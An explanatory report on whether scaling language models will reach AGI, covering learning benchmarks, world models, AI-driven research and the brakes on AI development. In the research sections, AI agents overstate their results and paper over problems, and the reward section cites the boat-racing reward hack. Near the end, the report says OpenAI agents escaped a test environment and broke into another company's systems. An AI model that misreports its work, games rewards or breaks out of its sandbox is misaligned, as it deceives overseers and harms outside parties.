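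The tests also compare AI with different groups of people. ARC Prize's baseline came from about 500 members of the public who had never seen the games and had no particular experience with puzzles. Epoch's standard is the work of employees who have had months or years to learn what their organisation wants. The instructions and examples given to the model contain some of what these employees know, but probably not all of it.

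Developers are also limited in what they can train for. A game has a definite goal, and a program can check thousands of attempts at it, but nobody has a program that can check whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones, which matches what Marcus expected of Astra.

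Amodei agrees that this is the risk to his forecast. He told Patel that he was about 90% confident of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and that his one bit of fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Patel replied that this doubt suggested a lack of faith in generalisation, since people get good at both easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks. Amodei said models already show "substantial generalization" from the first kind to the second, and his pessimistic case is that skills carry over only partly.

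So far, the evidence best fits the view that trained skills carry over only partly to new tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the results at least as good as a professional's. The best rate rose from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a large improvement on work that can't be graded automatically, but about five in six projects still fall below the professional standard. Epoch has dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that task. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow. If this continued through most of the economy, it would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, even if each task needed its own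 training.

### Why a model can't simply learn on the job

Patel told Amodei that models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from his interviews, but he can't coach them to do better. His human video editors become much more valuable over months as they learn his taste and what his audience likes. He doubts that AI will change the world enormously unless it can learn on the job like this. He thinks coding is an exception, because the codebase already contains much of what a programmer needs to know.

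Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning, goes further in the essay series *Foom & Doom* (2025). He stresses that people developed language, science and industry without anyone giving them training data. He expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm closer to the brain's rather than from a larger language model. His argument is about inventing whole fields from nothing, which is much harder than learning an interviewer's taste in clips.

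The obvious solution would be to let the model's weights change as it works. The trouble is that a network stores everything in the same weights, so new lessons can overwrite old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens even in a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is

a × (first input) + b × (second input).

Suppose the network has learned to answer 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0, using the weights a = 1 and b = 0. It must then learn to answer 3 when both inputs are 1. Its current answer is 1, which is 2 too low. Standard training raises both weights equally, because both affect the answer equally, and stops at a = 2 and b = 1. The new answer is right, but the network now gives 2 for the old question. The weights a = 1 and b = 2 would have got both right, but training used only the new example, so nothing steered it toward them.

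Mixing the old example back in would fix this. But a frontier model is trained on trillions of tokens, and the developer can't retrain it on all of them every time a customer corrects an invoice. Customers also teach the model different things, some of them confidential, so the developer would need to store each customer's changes separately or risk leaking one firm's information to another. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that a model that learns after release could acquire dangerous abilities it didn't have when the developer tested it.

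### Long contexts and written notes

For now, developers mostly work around the problem by retraining models every few months and relying on long contexts and written notes in between.

Amodei thinks that pretraining, reinforcement learning and learning in context may together be enough to produce a "country of geniuses", or at least get most of the way there. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Someone who read continuously through six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, would take in about 20 million tokens, not counting anything they saw without reading.

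Patel objected that context lengths had hardly grown for two years and that models get worse when the text is very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said the difficulty is storing all the keys and values in the chips' memory, and that models may do badly on long texts partly because they were trained on shorter ones. When GPT-6 Astra later came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI might have overcome one of the long-standing weaknesses with long contexts.

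But a model can have the past in its context without learning from it. Parth Asawa, a researcher at Berkeley, said in a talk reported by AI Engineer that remembering a fact doesn't necessarily show learning that will improve later work. A model might recall every correction an editor has made and still not identify what the corrections have in common. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test the difference. It gives AI systems sequences of tasks in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in each sequence share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, so a system that works out the structure should do better on later tasks.

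The simplest method did best on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, whose leaderboard covers 12 systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first by learning from earlier work in its context. The same model inside Claude Code, a much more elaborate scaffold, came third and cost about a quarter more. These models date from the first half of 2026, so the result is better evidence about scaffolds than about the newest models' abilities.

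### Practising a board game

Epoch AI's board-game test shows how quickly that has changed. Earthborne Rangers is a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The part used in the test takes an experienced player two to four hours. In the current version, a model plays ten times and can keep written notes, but only the last two games count toward its score, which has a maximum of 21.

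In the July launch report, Epoch AI found no sign of improvement even over 30 games. The models kept making the same tactical mistakes. Players lose cards to "fatigue", and a day in the game ends when the cards run out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, random play loses 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The models also kept choosing similar decks, although they had plenty of practice games to experiment in. A written guide with an expert's advice added only 2 to 3.5 points. Epoch concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by their training data.

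According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra then got perfect scores in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had found the same trick, so it was a legitimate discovery. But the card let players skip much of the strategy Epoch wanted to test, so Epoch banned it.

A high score can also come from being good at the game to begin with. To measure learning alone, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares two sets of runs:

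learning score = best of the last two games after eight practice games − best of two games with no practice.

In July, the gain from practice was around zero or negative. By October, most frontier models gained two or three points, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one version of the test. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games, almost as much as people do.

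The human figures come from only 13 people, and Epoch may have overstated how much they learned. It couldn't ask people to start again with no practice, so it compared their last two games with their first two, in which they knew the score didn't count. If it did overstate their learning, the AI result compares slightly better still. But the game has been a public benchmark since July, and developers could have trained on similar games.

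An outside audit by Generality Labs in July found that the models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch declined to make the models tidy their notes, because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted. Later models took better notes and learned more. The test never required their weights to change during play, so ordinary progress in models was enough to produce this kind of learning.

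This result supports Amodei more than Sutskever, at least for skills that somebody can write down. A good strategy for a card game fits on a few pages, but an editor's sense of when a pause has gone on too long may not. Patel's complaint was about that kind of skill. The test also covers far less than six months of work. Even excellent notes might not count as memory under Hendrycks's definition.

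Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Published research on changing the weights has so far mostly tried to help models learn more from each mistake during training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a January 2026 method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier errors. This could lower the cost of retraining a working model every night, because the model would need fewer attempts to learn the same thing. It would not by itself stop new lessons from overwriting old ones, and a developer would still have to decide when to retrain and what to keep.

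## Rival designs, and how long a missing idea would take to find

Some researchers think that weaknesses such as forgetting come from the design of language models, so more compute won't fix them. They propose three main alternatives: systems that predict abstract states of the world instead of words, systems that learn from their own experience without human data, and systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules.

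### JEPA and world models

A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, especially in response to actions. LeCun left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he explained at a conference in July 2026 why he considers language models a dead end.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess where every leaf on a tree will be in the next frame, which is nearly impossible and mostly useless. A JEPA instead predicts a compressed description of the scene, which can leave out whatever is unpredictable.

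Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the best-known example, which they built at Meta with LeCun. An encoder turns a video clip into lists of numbers, which are the compressed description. The training program hides parts of the clip, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the description of the hidden parts. Training lowers the distance

|P(E(visible parts)) − E′(whole clip)|,

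measured only on the hidden parts. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Without this copy, training could settle on an encoder that gives every clip the same description, which is very easy to predict but useless.

The team trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video and then froze it. They then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The predictor learned how a given movement changes the description.

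A person gives the system a picture of the goal, such as a cup on the far side of a table. The software tests hundreds of random movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and samples new movements near them. After several rounds, the arm makes the best movement found, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that did not appear in the training videos, with ten attempts per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. These are the average success rates:

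| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is impressive for a system that had never practised the tasks or received a reward. It also took only 16 seconds to plan each action. Cosmos, a world model that generates video, took four minutes per action, so moving a single cup would have taken over an hour.

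But people did part of the planning. For the last two tasks, they supplied pictures of two intermediate steps and decided in advance when the arm should move on to the next one. They also tried different camera positions until they found one that worked. The predictor also produces only one future, even when several are possible. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, reports that a version that predicts several futures has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments.

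Newer work lets the system set its own intermediate goals. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, stacks several predictors, each of which predicts twice as far ahead as the one below. The top level plans a rough route, and its predictions become goals for the next level down. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four.

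As LeCun's theory predicts, the higher levels kept track of where the robot was but lost the positions of its legs, which change too fast to predict far ahead. When all three levels shared one description, the robot succeeded only about half as often, so abstraction helped in addition to planning in stages. But three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the training recordings were too short. The planning tests were all in simulation, apart from an offline comparison using videos of real robots.

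JEPA is a rival to language models, but it also benefits from scaling. V-JEPA 2 is made of transformers, and more video, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised its average score on six recognition tests by four points. World models that generate images depend on scale too. In September, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced one that produces up to a minute of video. It is also partly a transformer, and the company reports that it improves with more training compute.

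World models may need a lot more of that compute. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which would put them at about the level of language models in 2019. The ideal training data for world models, first-person video of everyday tasks, is also much scarcer than text, so start-ups pay people to film themselves doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

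Investors have been generous anyway, giving AMI Labs over $1 billion even though it had no plans for revenue. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported in September that the leading companies would not discuss their products, and that even some of their partners and suppliers didn't know exactly what the companies were building.

### Whether language models have world models

LeCun's case would be weaker if language models already built world models of their own. Two experiments have tested this, with different results.

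In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style transformer on millions of randomly played games of Othello, a game in which players capture discs on a board of 64 squares. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", without the rules or any depiction of the board. After training, the model almost always predicted a legal move.

The transformer might have predicted legal moves by memorising which moves tend to follow which. To check, the researchers trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity, and the probe got nearly every square right. Then they altered the activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The transformer therefore had an internal representation of the board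 and used it to choose moves.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. The models gave nearly flawless directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from them was full of streets that don't exist, some in physically impossible positions. These errors mattered when the models had to reroute. In one model, forcing a detour at about 1% of turns made about a third of the routes fail.

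The variety of the training data seems to explain much of the difference. A model trained on random walks through Manhattan handled detours much better than one trained on the shortest routes, although its map was flawed too. Vafa's team also tested two of the Othello models. The one trained on random games passed, while the one trained on championship games failed, perhaps because good players never make most of the possible moves.

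The Othello result refutes the claim that predicting the next token can never produce a world model. The Manhattan result supports a weaker objection, that a model can predict very well and still have a poor picture of what it is predicting. A frontier model trains on far more varied data than either of these small models, but it also has to model much more than an Othello board. A defender of scaling can hope that enough variety will give the model an accurate picture of the world, and LeCun would have to show that it won't.

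### Learning without human data

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, wants AI to learn from its own experience without imitating people. His best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. The program uses these to search through possible continuations, and the search produces better move probabilities, π, than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training then lowers

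(z − v)² − π · log p.

The first part brings the estimate closer to the actual result, and the second brings the network's first guess closer to what the search found. A better network makes the next search better, so the program keeps improving without using any human games.

In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. But it needed 44 million practice games against itself, about 240 times as many as someone would play at ten a day for 50 years. It could practice this much because a computer can simulate chess exactly and very quickly, and the rules determine who won.

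Most work isn't like that, and a badly chosen reward can train a system to do the wrong thing. An article in Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, argues in the same article that language models pick up roughly normal human values from the text they train on. A system that learned only from rewards would not start with those values.

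Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that it had hired three people who worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar is an awkward precedent, though, because it began by imitating recorded human games, which DeepMind had not needed for chess, a less messy game.

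Ineffable has no product yet, so the case for this route still depends mostly on results in games. Like JEPA, this route needs a lot of compute, so a chip shortage would slow Silver down too. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, thought in 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning might produce AGI in 2025. He became more doubtful after seeing test scores rise without a matching rise in reliability outside the lab, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview. Tworek now thinks that trial and error is only one way to learn from experience. It suits learning to kick a football, but someone learning maths may read definitions, compare ideas and think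 them over without any external reward.

Tworek and Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini, have founded Core Automation to look for a design that keeps learning after release. Anil also points out that text passes through a fixed number of layers before a transformer outputs a token, which limits how much reasoning the model can do in one pass. The model can get around this by writing out a chain of thought, but this is slow because it generates one token at a time. Neither founder thinks the new design has to abandon the transformer completely.

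### Neurosymbolic hybrids

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is a clearer example of a neurosymbolic system than a chatbot with a Python session. A rule-based program deduces everything it can from the facts given in a geometry problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the rule-based program tries again.

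AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a rule-based proof engine. The model suggests additions to the diagram that would be hard to write rules for, and the engine does the proving, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the average for gold medallists.

Its weakness is that somebody has to write the rules. That is feasible for geometry, but nobody has a complete set of rules for running an office or choosing a research question. General models also caught up quickly. In 2025, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad while working in ordinary language, without a geometry engine. This is what one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson. Rules still help with checking, as when Astra put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean.

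Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind and now runs Unreasonable Labs, argues that language models alone can't produce truly new ideas. He told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a net, which has small holes however densely you weave it. He thinks people come up with concepts such as entropy by changing their network of concepts, whereas a language model, once trained, can only recombine what it has stored. Unreasonable therefore adds a structure of concepts that can change after training.

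The company's early demonstration doesn't show this. An engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered lattice of scales like a butterfly's wing. When two journalists from Transformer gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced something similar that looked passable to them. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so the idea wasn't new to either system.

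*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) gives better evidence of what rules can add. It describes a program with no neural network that looks for the simplest set of rules behind a puzzle. The program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the combination beats either part alone. That is far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8%, although the tasks and hardware were not exactly the same. So far, rules have made this kind of reasoning much cheaper but haven't taken it beyond what large models can do.

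### What researchers and company leaders expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large society of AI researchers, published a survey with 475 respondents. In it, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Brodsky reports in *Beyond big models* that most also thought that deep learning alone would not be enough and that AI needs structured reasoning and a better grasp of cause and effect.

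The survey shows that doubts about scaling were mainstream among researchers, but it is weak evidence about the claim developers now rely on. "Current approaches" might or might not include scaffolds, tools and the design changes of the next few years. The survey is also old, from a time when the best models could manage software tasks of about an hour. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, complained to Brodsky that models which solve Olympiad problems still fail at simple arithmetic. A code tool now prevents many of those arithmetic errors.

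Company leaders have become less definite. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. About fourteen months later he bet on a new architecture and, according to Marcus, added that he would look for "a mega breakthrough". Hassabis gives even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. Sutskever is more sceptical than either of them and thinks models lack a principle that people use to learn.

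OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. This shows that OpenAI thinks the search is worth paying for. It doesn't show that OpenAI thinks AGI depends on it, because a design that reached the same results with a tenth of the compute would be worth many times his salary.

### Alexander's estimate of the wait

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputed the common inference that if AGI needs a new idea, it must be decades away.

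His estimate uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose the leading idea in a field has been on top for a years, and a bigger one will replace it after another t years. If today is a random moment in its reign, then the fraction of the reign already over, a/(a + t), is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It follows that

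P(wait longer than t) = a / (a + t).

To find how long the wait has to be for a 25% chance of success, set the right-hand side to 75%. The answer is t = a/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 25% chance of another idea that big within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a little over five years for an idea of that size. The same formula gives the rest of the distribution:

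| Chance that the idea has arrived | Transformer-sized idea | Idea the size of deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander is right that a one-in-four chance of finding a transformer-sized idea within three to five years is far too high to dismiss AGI as a distant problem. But the table also partly supports the sceptics, since the idea is just as likely to take more than 27 years. Alexander remarks that people who believe in language models expect AGI in about three to five years too, but this compares the optimistic end of the table's forecast with the middle of theirs.

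The result also depends heavily on how big the missing idea is. If it is as big as chain-of-thought reasoning, which was two years old, the 25% point comes after eight months. If it is as big as neural networks, which date from the 1950s, that point comes after more than 20 years. Nobody knows how big an idea continual learning needs.

Alexander's own list of landmarks allows a rough check of the formula. It has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, when the perceptron was nine years old, the formula would have given even odds of a new landmark by 1985. The actual wait was 34 years. The formula gave a wait that long a 21% chance, so this example doesn't refute it, but it does show that the wait can be much longer than the even-odds estimate.

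Alexander expects today's much larger pool of researchers, and later AI systems, to find the next idea faster than Lindy's law predicts. He argues that although the easy ideas are found first, fields usually recruit enough people as they grow to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and AI has recruited exceptionally fast.

The next big idea may not be the one AGI needs. An architecture that cut the cost of pretraining a hundredfold would be at least as exciting as the transformer, but the resulting models might still be unable to remember what happened a few days earlier. AGI may also need more than one idea. If it needs two as big as the transformer, and the searches for them are independent, the chance of finding both within three years is about 6%, compared with 25% for one.

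Alexander also considers the delay between finding an idea and using it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which would be faster now because developers already have the computers. This is plausible if the new design runs well on those computers. Anil warns that a design that is better in theory but inefficient on real hardware has no practical value, and today's chips and software are very well suited to transformers.

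Alexander expects developers to stay with language models as long as scaling works. If it stops working, he thinks developers will spend a few confused months trying the ideas they already have, and then progress will continue at the old rate. He concludes that extrapolating from current trends is the best forecast even if a new paradigm turns out to be necessary. But scaling might never clearly stop working. A model that can't learn on the job could keep setting records for years on tests that don't require it, so the trend could continue without revealing that the ability was missing.

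### Whether AI could find the idea itself

Scaling could still lead to AGI indirectly if language models became good enough researchers to invent their own replacement. Marblestone told Transformer that scaling does not have to solve continual learning automatically, because a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve" it. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be hard for language models to get outside the current paradigm.

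AI already does a lot of work at the companies that build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used over $600 of AI computation a day, at the prices the company charges customers. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

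OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced. OpenAI also reported that, over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

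AI that works at the level of a supervised intern can still speed up the search for new ideas by helping people test more of them. Coming up with the ideas takes a different skill, and AI has so far done poorly on tests of that skill.

Epoch AI's test, which Owen and Bye describe, comes closest to the question. Epoch gave AI agents a problem that human researchers had solved with a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. The agents had to invent something that improved training by as much, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models already knew of the method and did better, but still fell short.

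The human method was a modest advance, much smaller than the transformer, so a low score is fairly strong evidence that these models were not ready to find something bigger. But the test covered only one problem, and better models existed by the end of the year. It is also hard to repeat fairly, because new models learn about recent methods in training.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on broader questions. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer it. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and firmly rejected both.

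The agents' failures had more to do with judgement than technical skill. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that they proposed some directions the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of fixing the work. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for AI calls unspent.

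The team acknowledges that the study covers only two papers, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions, and that two of the lead researchers are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Team members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions. A better scaffold might help with the second problem.

More encouraging results have been judged by lower standards. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a system that wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The company Prime Intellect tested newer models on an AI research task without internet access. The models differed a lot in how well they chose and ran experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*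 (2026) examined public records of algorithmic efficiency on seven problems, from compressing text to playing chess, and found no clear acceleration by August, although it did find one in mathematics.

Inside Anthropic, though, METR found that AI had probably helped speed up progress, and according to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Both findings can be true if AI is very good at the work that follows a breakthrough. Anthropic itself made the same distinction in June, when it announced that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November, reports that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge the results.

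Kirgis's team points out that the parts AI can't do would soon limit the whole process. This is Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of research s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI speeds up half of the work of research a hundredfold, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If it speeds up 90% of the work by that much, research goes about nine times as fast. The remaining tenth then takes up most of the time, and if that tenth is deciding which strange idea deserves a year's work, faster coding won't help much.

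How well AI can find the missing idea may therefore depend on which idea it is. A computer can score a more efficient architecture, of the kind Altman has in mind, by the loss a network reaches with a given amount of compute, and agents are good at improving scores like that. But the transformer's advantage over older networks was small at first and grew with scale, so an agent that ran only small experiments might reject the right design. A way for AI to keep learning on the job is even harder to search for automatically, because researchers are only beginning to agree on how to measure it.

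## What a brake is, and the argument that competition rules one out

Developers can find out how far today's methods go only by continuing to train models, whatever ideas are still missing. The no-brake claim is that nothing is stopping them from doing so.

A brake is anything that slows AI development, even if it doesn't stop it and nobody intended it. For example, a chip shortage is a brake if it delays the start of a training run by two months.

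Brakes can act on training, on release, or on the resources a developer needs. A brake on release still lets a company use the model internally. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it had not released, so a ban on selling that model would not have prevented the proof. Nor would it stop OpenAI from using the model to help build its successor.

It also matters who applies the brake, because a company can lift its own pause in an afternoon, whereas a government usually takes longer to repeal a law. Finally, some brakes stop the work, some slow it, and some only attach conditions. Anthropic has put a temporary brake on training by delaying pretraining of its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In September the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them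 to independent audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

| Brake | Acts on | Who applies it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery of chips | Resources | A supplier, unintentionally | Slows |
| Anthropic's delay | Training | The developer | Slows |
| White House accord | Training and release | The developers, by agreement with the president | Attaches conditions |
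| A legal ban on superintelligence (proposed) | Training | Governments | Stops |

The test of a brake is how much later or smaller the work is than it would have been otherwise. Suppose a company plans a training run for November, but its chips won't arrive until January. Announcing a safety pause until January would delay nothing, whereas the same pause would delay the run by two months if the chips were already in place. Outsiders rarely know a company's plans well enough to tell these cases apart.

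A brake on one company may not slow the whole field. If a developer pauses for three months and its customers and staff move to a rival, the developer loses three months but the field may lose almost no time.

### Three readings of "nothing is stopping them"

People who say that nothing is stopping AI developers may mean any of three things:

- Nothing acts on them at all.
- Nothing binding acts on them, meaning nothing that they couldn't drop whenever they liked.
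- Nothing acts on them that would prevent AGI.

A single real delay refutes the claim that nothing acts. Refuting the claim that nothing binding acts requires a delay that the developer could not have cancelled. The claim that nothing would prevent AGI is much harder to refute, because even a five-year delay is consistent with it. It is easy to confuse these claims. For example, someone might argue convincingly that AGI can't be prevented, then conclude that there is no point in trying to slow it down, which doesn't follow.

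Amodei's best-known statement on the subject is about whether AI can be stopped. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he called AI progress "inexorable" and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." But the same essay proposes a brake. Amodei suggested that if export controls on chips gave democracies a lead of a year or two over China, they could use part of it to learn to understand AI systems before building the most powerful ones. Without a lead, he thought, any slowdown would be essentially impossible.

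By the autumn of 2026 Amodei wanted to slow AI development as well as steer it. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. (He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.) These are mostly reasons why stopping would be undesirable, and they don't show that it's infeasible. If enough powerful people came to see stopping as desirable, it might become feasible. In December Amodei said he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

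Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Bessent's government could impose a binding brake, so his remarks are best read as an explanation of why it chooses not to. They support the claim that no binding brake is in place, but they don't show that a pause is impossible. They also leave open what the United States would do if China agreed to one.

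Critics describe the same situation as a scandal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced that week that he was leaving Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, though he also defended Anthropic, saying it was trying its best. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, partly blames the companies for the lack of rules, pointing out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

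The complaint is that no binding brake is operating now, and it would make little sense as a claim that none ever could. The White House accord fits this complaint well. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The claim that nothing acts as a brake was already false by then, because OpenAI had paused some of its frontier work in August after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

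### The race argument

Bessent's remark is a short version of the usual argument that no brake can hold. In full, it goes like this:

1. Whoever reaches AGI first gains far more than anyone who comes later.
2. A developer that holds back alone loses ground, and does little for safety because its rivals carry on.
3. So each developer does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.
4. So no developer will stop alone.

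The same argument applies to countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that it treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither defected. They reject the argument, mainly because they think it overstates the benefits of racing and leaves out much of the danger.

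A simple game shows how much the argument from competition depends on the danger. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 6, and if both race, each gets 4. But if one or both race, there is a probability q of a catastrophe, in which case each gets −20 instead.

A developer that races while its rival holds back therefore gets, on average,

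10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q.

The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Developer | Rival | Average payoff to the developer | No danger | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Holds back | 10 − 30q | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Holds back | Races | −20q | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Races | Races | 4 − 24q | 4 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

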